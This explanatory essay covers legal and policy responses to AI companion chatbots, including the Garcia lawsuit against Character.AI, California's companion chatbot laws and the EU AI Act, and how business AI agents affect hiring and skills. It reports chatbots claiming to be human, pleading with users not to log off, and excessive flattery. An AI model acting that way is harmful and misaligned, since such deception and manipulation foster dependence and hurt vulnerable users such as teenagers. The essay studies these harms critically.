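Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied companion apps) developed a conversational model at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. This account comes from the allegations in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, as set out in the US District Court for the Middle District of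 Florida's *Order* (2025).

Character.AI's users chat with characters such as fictional heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists, and can create their own. The basic app was free, and a premium version cost $9.99 a month. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Garcia alleged that the company designed the characters to seem human. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and showed moving dots as if they were typing, and many insisted they were real people when users asked.

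Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. That would put him at or near the top of the four-level scale of dependence that Sharma and colleagues later used. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

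A year later, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, starting in late November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without admitting liability or disclosing the terms. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month under the state's consumer protection law.

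Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of the platform, with a bid of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

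The sale also includes people's conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for the sale. Character.AI says that it is not selling to a data buyer, and that users' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories. It will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. Adults attached to a character will still have to rely on what Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, called a "mystery company".

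### When a chatbot counts as a product

Garcia relied partly on product liability law. If a defective product injures someone, strict liability can make the manufacturer pay even if it took reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Strict liability covers only products, so Character.AI's lawyers argued that the app was a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* adds that they relied on the app being software, not a tangible good.

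The legal guide that Florida's courts follow lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Courts generally do not count words and ideas as products. A novel's binding may be a product, but its story is not, even if it inspires a reader to do something dangerous. A chatbot is hard to classify because almost everything it gives users is words.

Judge Anne Conway dealt with this on 21 May 2025 by separating the app's design from what its characters expressed. She drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. That court had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any idea it conveyed. Conway ruled that Character.AI was likewise a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. The alleged defects she listed included the failure to check users'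 ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms.

### How courts decide whether a design is defective

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the danger outweighs the benefits. A chair that collapses under a person of average weight fails the first test. A court might use the second to judge a power saw, because everyone expects a saw to be dangerous but it might have had a better guard.

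The guard would be a feasible alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost without spoiling the product. Many states require the injured person to propose one. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Florida does not, but such a design can still be persuasive evidence there.

In an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Character.AI's companions responded to about a quarter of goodbyes with clinging replies. Suppose a mother claims that these replies kept her 15-year-old son talking late into the night for months and that he became seriously ill as a result.

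Under the consumer-expectation test, the mother could argue that people expect an app to let them leave. The company could answer that someone who picks a possessive vampire character expects him to be possessive. The test also concerns safety, and many people would find a possessive reply from the chatbot distasteful but not dangerous. The mother's case would be stronger if the jury considered what families expect of an app rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

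Under the risk-utility test, the replies have little benefit beyond making a story more dramatic. But the measured risk is small too, since even the most effective reply in the researchers' experiment kept adults talking for only about 80 seconds longer. The mother would need evidence that the effect is much greater for a lonely teenager who hears such replies every night. She could easily propose an alternative, because a companion can say goodbye, as the wellness app Flourish did throughout the audit. She would also have to show that the alternative would have made a difference to her son, because the replies did not cause his illness if he would have stayed up just as late with a companion that said goodbye.

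The company would probably add that a plea to stay is an expression, which Conway's definition of a product excludes. The mother could reply that she objects to a tendency the company allowed in its model, whatever the character was talking about. Conway's distinction does not settle this argument, because developers design a chatbot largely by training it to say some things more often than others.

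### What the May 2025 ruling decided

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the court to end a case before anyone has tested the evidence. She had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true and decide whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the suit a novel case about design defects in consumer AI.

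Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. On negligence, she rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app gave it a duty like a hospital's towards a patient in its custody. But she accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, which was enough for a duty of care. She also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping the company, because Garcia claimed that Google knew of the dangers and had supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs.

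In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought such lawsuits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective, so other plaintiffs can learn from the ruling how to get past the first stage but not how to win.

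### Free speech, user choice and causation

Character.AI's broadest defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Its lawyers argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, as players do with video games, not that the chatbot itself has rights. Conway let the company argue on its users' behalf but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the lawyers had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested in a Supreme Court case about social media that a company that leaves a decision to an AI may not be making an expressive choice.

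The free-speech group FIRE objected that this view of AI output was too narrow and dismissive. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called for an immediate appeal because early rulings on a new medium can influence the law for a long time. Its concern is reasonable, since people write stories with companions, and a story is still valuable to its reader even if a machine wrote half of it.

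Even if chatbot output is speech, the defence does not protect every feature equally. A rule that limits a 14-year-old to an hour of chat, or stops an app from sending notifications at midnight, applies whatever the characters say. A rule against flattery or romance restricts what they may say, so a company has a better chance of overturning it.

Companies also point to the choices of users and their families. Character.AI argued that Garcia had not claimed that she monitored her son's use of technology or read software warnings. Under Florida law, a person who ignored a warning, or already knew of the danger, cannot blame the injury on a lack of warning. Conway replied that Garcia did not have to show a history of heeding warnings to bring the claim, and Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The argument from choice is stronger for adults, who can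 decide for themselves how to spend their time, although the farewell experiments suggest that people do not always stay because they are enjoying themselves.

Causation may be the hardest point for families to prove. A teenager who uses a companion heavily may also be depressed, isolated at school or spending hours on other apps. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, thought social media was causing his problems. Research showing that companions make users slightly worse off on average would help a plaintiff only a little, because a court has to decide what happened to one person.

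### Suits against OpenAI and the verdict on social media

OpenAI faces similar claims about a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product.

Three other suits concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These cases test whether Conway's reasoning extends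 to a general chatbot, but they have little to do with dependence, since the alleged harm comes from information rather than a bond with the chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened an investigation that grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September a federal judge sent the case, which also names Altman, back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to block ChatGPT's development and restrict OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

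Florida and Kentucky are using consumer protection law, which may let them achieve more than a family could by suing. A state can usually ask a court to stop a deceptive or unfair practice without proving that it caused a particular person's death, and an injunction can change a product for everyone who uses it.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the addictive design of their apps had harmed her as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. The verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for features that keep people using an app, and that it is possible to prove causation. It does not bind other courts, and the case concerned social media, where users mostly see material made by other users. A chatbot company trains the system that writes the replies, so it may have a harder time blaming someone else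 for the content.

### What the laws on companion chatbots require

Legislatures can set rules before an injury leads to a lawsuit. California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot can fit this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a friend. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general chatbots too.

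New York passed its law earlier, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes its transparency and safety provisions as similar. Connecticut has since addressed companion chatbots in SB 5. In September 2026, California went further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text.

The laws impose three kinds of duty: telling people they are talking to an AI, responding when someone is in crisis, and limiting the techniques that keep people talking.

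| Law | Disclosure | Crisis response | Engagement techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help | No specific limits |
| California's SB 243 | Tell users if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; always tell known minors | Have a published protocol that includes referral to a crisis service | Remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
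| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Give children regular notices in language they can understand | Refer children to help; in an imminent emergency, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | Limit children's time, notifications and memory by default; take reasonable measures against flattery, romance and discouraging breaks |
| European Union's AI Act | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious | No specific duty | Do not use manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm |

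Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to meet and probably does the least to reduce dependence. Most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. A break reminder every three hours is not much more effective, since a boy who chats for two and a half hours every night will never see one.

Crisis protocols could save lives, but they apply only once someone is in danger. A companion chatbot could follow all of them and still plead with an isolated teenager not to log off.

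### How Adam's Law limits engagement

Adam's Law regulates the design itself. By default, a child will be able to chat for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. Garcia (2025) had complained to a Senate committee about memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Only a parent with a linked account can change these default settings, so users' tendency to leave defaults alone will, unusually, limit engagement.

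The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from saying certain things to children. The chatbot must not discourage them from taking breaks, suggest they need to return often, claim to have emotions or ask them to buy something to keep the relationship going. It also must not simulate romantic interest, encourage children to rely on it for emotional support or flatter them excessively. These rules cover many of the clinging farewells in the audit and the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025. They restrict speech more directly than the time limits do, so they are more open to a First Amendment challenge.

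Large companies will have to commission independent audits by 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million, which probably include most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue if a child suffers actual harm.

OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One reason may be that large developers can afford age checks and audits more easily than small ones. The law also exempts operators from most of its obligations if they keep minors out, requiring only that they check ages and publish an explanation of how they do it. It could therefore lead some companies to exclude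 teenagers, as Character.AI did, and leave the product for adults unchanged. A company that does not check ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, including a two-hour daily limit that few companies are likely to want to impose on paying adults.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the break reminders, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. As the two laws are worded, California's children will have fewer specific protections during those six months than they have now. The suicide protocol for all users will stay in force.

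### The European rules

The EU's AI Act also protects adults. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" is arguably manipulative. But one extra minute of chat is not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that months of such replies cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

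A separate EU directive on product liability applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so the legislation itself answers the question Conway had to answer by comparison with the Lyft app. It also allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm.

### Dependence without an injury

Nearly all of these rules apply only when someone has been injured or is at risk of serious injury. In Garcia's suit, her son's dependence on the app mattered because it helped explain his death. If he had needed the characters every day but otherwise stayed well, she would have had little to sue over. SB 243 lets people sue only if a violation injured them, and under Adam's Law a child's emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

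The owner of the letting agency who can no longer write a decent letter has no such injury. ChatGPT may count as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, but for an adult user the law would require only that it tell her it is an AI, if she could mistake it for a person, and provide help in a suicidal crisis. If she used a tool built only for business tasks, SB 243 would not apply. Adam's Law likewise exempts employers that provide chatbots to their staff. Her assistant could not use either law to challenge losing her job.

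The laws will also produce little information about dependence. From July 2027, companion chatbot companies must report to California each year on how often they referred users to crisis services and on their suicide protocols. SB 243 limits the reports to this information, so they will not show how long people use companions or whether they find it hard to stop. Adam's Law requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, but only the risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Those categories would not clearly cover the harm to a pupil who never learns to write an essay because a chatbot writes them all.

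## Business products that do the work instead of assisting with it

The laws on companion chatbots mostly don't cover AI used at work. Employers choose those products, often for hundreds of people at once, from what sellers have decided to build. An assistant helps an employee who still does the task, while an agent can take over the whole task and return finished work, so that people only handle the cases it passes to them and correct its mistakes.

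### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Intercom sell

Companies usually pay a monthly fee for each employee who uses an assistant. An agent that works alone doesn't need an employee to use it, so sellers often charge by use or by result. OpenAI and Anthropic let businesses build their models into other software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved.

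| Product | What it does | What the customer pays for | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots, on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise | Looks through connected apps for things to do and prepares them | A subscription | Approves sensitive actions |
| Anthropic's Claude, including Cowork | Turns scattered files into reports, checklists and slides | A subscription, or use through the API | Checks the result, while a second model checks risky actions along the way |
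| Intercom's Fin | Answers customers' questions | Each resolved conversation | Takes over the conversations that Fin passes on |

Cowork has been available on phones and the web since July 2026, and it can continue a task while the user's computer is off. In a sample of 1.2 million sessions, a third of its use was for business processes, such as preparing checklists for new employees, and another 16% was for slides, documents and proposals. CFi.CN's *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026) reports that Anthropic presents these as the chores around a person's real job. It also notes that the company had earlier talked more about job losses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Checklists and spreadsheets may, however, be most of an office administrator's job.

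OpenAI and Anthropic also send engineers to large customers' offices to fit the models to the customers' systems, as iTiger's *The secret weapon in enterprise AI* describes. OpenAI advertises these jobs as involving up to 50% travel, and Anthropic concentrates on regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. An engineer who builds a customer's workflow helps decide which cases the agent finishes and which go to a person, so the seller's influence can extend well beyond the product's defaults.

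### One customer-service desk, two designs

Suppose an online furniture shop receives 1,000 messages a day and has 20 employees who each answer 50. The figures in this example are invented, except for the productivity gain from an assistant.

With an assistant, an employee opens a message about a late sofa and finds a draft reply based on the order history. She corrects and sends it. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research on customer support which found that such help raises productivity by about 14% on average and about 35% for less experienced workers. With a 14% gain, each employee answers 57 messages a day instead of 50, so the shop needs 18 people rather than 20. It could keep all 20 and reply faster, or not replace the next two who leave.

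An agent answers customers directly. It resolves 600 messages a day and passes the other 400 to employees, including large refunds, angry customers and questions it cannot classify. These take longer, so each employee handles 40 a day and the shop needs ten people. A supervisor reads a sample of the agent's replies afterwards.

| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that people answer each day | 1,000 | 400 |
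| Employees needed | 18 | 10 |
| Seller's monthly income | $540 (18 seats at $30) | $12,000 (12,000 resolutions at $1) |
| Human review | Every reply, before the customer sees it | Cases passed on, and a sample of the rest |

Both designs reduce the number of people the shop needs, so an assistant can also displace workers. But a seller that charges per seat loses income when the shop cuts staff, while one that charges per resolution earns more when the agent hands fewer cases to staff. That income also depends on how the seller counts resolutions. When Intercom launched Fin, it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, which would include customers who gave up.

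The assistant helps beginners most, and they learn by answering the easy messages. The agent answers those messages itself, so a beginner would start with refund disputes, and the shop might prefer to hire someone who has handled them before.

### How Anthropic counts automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divided the work. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user gives a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", or works in a feedback loop, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user develops a piece of work together with Claude, learns something or has their own work checked.

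On Claude.ai, augmentation and automation are close to even. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November, as PPC Land reports. Automation was far more common in business use through the API when Anthropic first measured it, at 77% in its September 2025 report. Fortune (2025) put collaborative use at 12%.

The API figure has since fallen, but it isn't clear how much behaviour has changed. PPC Land describes a sharp fall in automation by February 2026 and attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic says augmentation through the API rose only slightly over the same period. The 77% is best treated as a 2025 baseline.

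None of these percentages measures how many jobs AI has taken over. The furniture shop's software might send each message to Claude and show the reply to an employee, who rewrites half of it. Anthropic's records would contain the instruction and the answer but not the employee's edits, so the exchange would probably count as automation. Use that counts as augmentation can also replace jobs. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could manage without junior analysts after its executives began using AI to write their own database queries. An hour that an executive spends refining a query with Claude would count as augmentation, even though the company no longer hires junior analysts.

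Anthropic's June 2026 report contains better evidence about design. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same kinds of task. For example, people writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used the same family of models, Sonnet.

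Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People who open Claude Code may already have wanted to delegate more, so the product may not account for the whole gap in delegation.

### How much an agent can finish

The Remote Labor Index measures how much work a customer could hand over completely to AI. It gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

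The difference matters commercially. Suppose a company has 100 projects that would each take a professional ten hours, or 1,000 hours in all, and that checking an agent's attempt at one takes two and a half hours. The company has to check every attempt because it doesn't know in advance which are good, and a professional then redoes the failures.

- At a success rate of 2.5%, checking takes 250 hours and redoing the failures takes 975. The total is 1,225 hours, so the company would do better without the agent.
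- At 41%, checking still takes 250 hours, but redoing the failures takes 590. The total is 840 hours, a saving of 16%.

In this example, the agent starts to save time once it succeeds on more than a quarter of projects. Most of the remaining cost is human work, which the company can reduce by waiting for a better agent or by checking less. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, which many tasks inside a company lack.

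Companies can come under strong pressure to check their agents' work less, as Anthropic's own experience shows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's own economic researchers, reports that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. A manager could reduce those delays by hiring more reviewers or by letting the agents proceed without them.

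### Few layoffs, but less hiring

For *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, Anthropic researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from companies that did not replace people who resigned. Neely reports that one company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to help introduce it.

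The first job losses may fall on people outside the company. Nine of the 58 had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Many of the contractors were abroad. If a call centre in another country loses a contract and dismisses 200 people, those losses won't appear in the American client's records or in counts of American layoffs.

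The interviews help explain how companies reduce hiring, but they cannot show how common this is. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the researchers chose the companies for variety. All of them were customers of the company asking the questions, and managers might be slow to tell a supplier about dismissals, even anonymously. A manager who says that AI let her hire fewer people is also comparing the present with a plan or a guess. One start-up said it would have needed four times as many employees without AI, but nobody can check how many it would have hired, or whether it could have paid them.

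Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for its own workforce. Since early 2025, the junior share of its new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size over this period. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. For example, a staff of 100 with 21 juniors would have grown to 300 with 42.

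Anthropic attributes the shift to AI, but a company growing this quickly may also want experienced people for other reasons. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, since Anthropic was about to list its shares (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)). Presenting Claude as able to replace junior staff is also good advertising for it.

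### What payroll records show about young workers

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they cover firms that are not promoting an AI product or explaining a plan. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. It adjusts for anything that affected a whole firm at once. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar fall.

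The researchers then used Anthropic's Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly used it to augment their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. This is the best evidence that how people use AI affects jobs, as well as how much they use it.

This evidence is still indirect because the index records how people used Claude, not how the firms in the payroll data used AI. The index can also misclassify cases such as an API request with a human reviewer or an executive who no longer needs an analyst. Occupations that are easy to automate may also have been losing young workers for other reasons. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring, although the results were similar when the researchers excluded technology firms. According to Neely's summary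 of the Stanford work, young workers' employment has lagged mostly because of weaker hiring, and the researchers leave open how much of this AI caused.

Other strong studies have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots used them much more, but their earnings and hours hardly differed from those of other workers. Research by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, discussed in MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025), found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

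Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that Anthropic's March 2026 study also found no rise in mass unemployment, but some slowing in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Switzer notes the researchers' point that young people who were not hired might have stayed in their old jobs, found work in another occupation or gone back to study. Economists at Goldman Sachs found no link between AI exposure and jobs across the economy, but companies that discussed AI in relation to their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others (Fortune, 2025).

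Companies that used AI heavily increased employment by around 10% in their first two years of using it, according to Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*. Firms that are already expanding can more easily afford new technology, so AI may not have caused the growth. A heavy user might also grow by winning customers from a rival that then shrinks, in which case its growth would be weak evidence of a rise in total employment.

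These results conflict less than they seem to. If one worker in 50 is a young person in a highly exposed occupation, a 13% fall in employment among this group would lower total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which a study of the whole economy could easily miss. Goldman Sachs later estimated that AI had reduced American payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over a year, according to CBS News. That is about 190,000 jobs in a country with around 160 million workers.

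The Danish study examined people who already had jobs, so it would have revealed less about people employers never hired. The data in several of these studies end in 2024 or 2025, when agents could complete only a small fraction of the projects they can complete now. The studies are good evidence that chatbots did not quickly reduce employment, but weak evidence about agents that finish the work.

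### Losing the skills needed to check the work

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how Claude was changing their work. They reported using Claude for 59% of their work, though more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Many could now do tasks outside their specialism. One backend engineer, for example, built a complex user interface.

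Some also worried about getting less practice. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding a fault reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the system fits together. If Claude finds the fault instead, the engineer saves the afternoon but does not learn this. Anthropic calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to check Claude's code, and those skills may fade as Claude writes more of it.

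Engineers disagreed about how much losing skills mattered. One admitted to losing some but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said worrying about getting rusty made sense only if programming might one day return to how it was before AI. Several did some tasks without Claude to stay sharp. A senior engineer noticed that he mostly used Claude when he already knew what a good answer looked like. He had learned to recognize one the hard way, and thought a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to learn to do so.

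The survey measured opinions, not skill. Responses were not anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. Anthropic's much larger 2026 survey, of about 9,700 Claude users, had more hopeful results. In that survey, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated more were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills while believing that they are learning. An engineer could also gain one skill, such as building interfaces, while losing another, such as tracing faults.

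Colleagues also teach each other less when Claude answers their questions. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code and Cowork, has said that some employees found working with Claude Code lonely (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*).

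Hiring fewer juniors would make all of this more serious for a company. Neely argues that a firm that stops hiring juniors for five years will have no mid-level experts in ten. It could recruit them from elsewhere, but not if its competitors have stopped training people too. The firm may not need those experts if agents improve fast enough, but a company that cuts its trainees now is betting on that and will have few ways to reverse the decision later.

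### Depending on one supplier

A company can also become dependent on a particular seller. Before the furniture shop buys its agent, its 20 employees can answer everything, so it has a good alternative. The agent costs $12,000 a month and replaces ten people who earn, say, $3,500 each, or $35,000 in total. The shop would refuse to pay more than $2.92 per resolution, because above that price people are cheaper.

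Two years later, the ten people have gone. If the seller raises the price to $3.50, the agent costs $42,000 a month, $7,000 more than the old wages. The shop might still pay, because it would have to recruit and train ten people before it could switch the agent off. A rival could charge less, but the shop would have to move its refund rules, warehouse connections and record of past mistakes to the new agent, then test everything again. If the first seller's engineers built the workflow, the shop may have no one who fully understands it.

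Access can also end for reasons unrelated to price. Kelly Services' *Need to Know Briefing* (2026) reports that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended in early 2026 with an order to federal agencies to stop using Claude. An agency that had reorganised its work around Claude would have had more to rebuild than one that used it as one of several assistants and could presumably switch to another.

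Buyers can limit this risk. The shop could keep its rules and test cases in a form that any supplier's model can use, and send a tenth of its messages to a second supplier so it knows switching would work. It could also have employees answer some of the easy messages. These measures cost money every month and help only if something goes wrong, so a manager under pressure to cut costs may drop them.

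### Designing for the parts of work people value

When workers choose what to delegate, they tend to hand off the tasks they dislike. Anthropic's engineers said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not have enjoyed, and one was less likely to use Claude the more excited he was about a task. An employer who buys an agent to cut costs has no particular reason to choose the same tasks.

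Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks, and used language models to extend the ratings to about 10,000 more. Tasks with high exposure to AI were more strongly associated with creativity, happiness and freedom, while those with low exposure involved more personal contact and emotional awareness. Choosing what to automate based on what AI can do could therefore remove some of the tasks people like best.

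The researchers also asked 197 developers which traits they would build into an AI system for these tasks. Developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. The four researchers, two of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory, recruited the developers through an online panel. Most were software or data engineers who use AI at work, so their answers don't show what product managers at OpenAI or Anthropic intend. The researchers measured exposure using patents, which indicate what inventors have tried to automate and may differ from what employers hand over to AI.

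An employee at the furniture shop who dislikes routine questions about delivery dates but enjoys helping people choose a sofa might welcome an agent that handles only the delivery questions. The agent's seller could let staff choose which kinds of message to answer themselves and give them a draft only when they ask for one. Ranjit and colleagues found that workers and developers both wanted systems that adapt to the individual, so this setting might be popular, but it would also reduce the number of resolutions the seller could charge for.

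### The seller's decisions and the employer's

Employers decide whether to dismiss people, leave jobs empty or use the time AI saves for something else. Companies with the same product have made different decisions. The company whose executives wrote their own queries gave up on junior analysts, but a law firm in Anthropic's interviews had junior and senior lawyers review Claude's drafts together so that the juniors would still develop judgment. Employers also decide who benefits. Of the uses of AI with a clear benefit in those interviews, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu. At one company, staff were reluctant to tell an executive that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

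Nearly six in ten companies admit to blaming AI for layoffs or hiring slowdowns when the real reason is financial, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). Companies can also misjudge what an AI product has achieved. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. It reversed the decision the next month, after the employees' union objected that calls were increasing.

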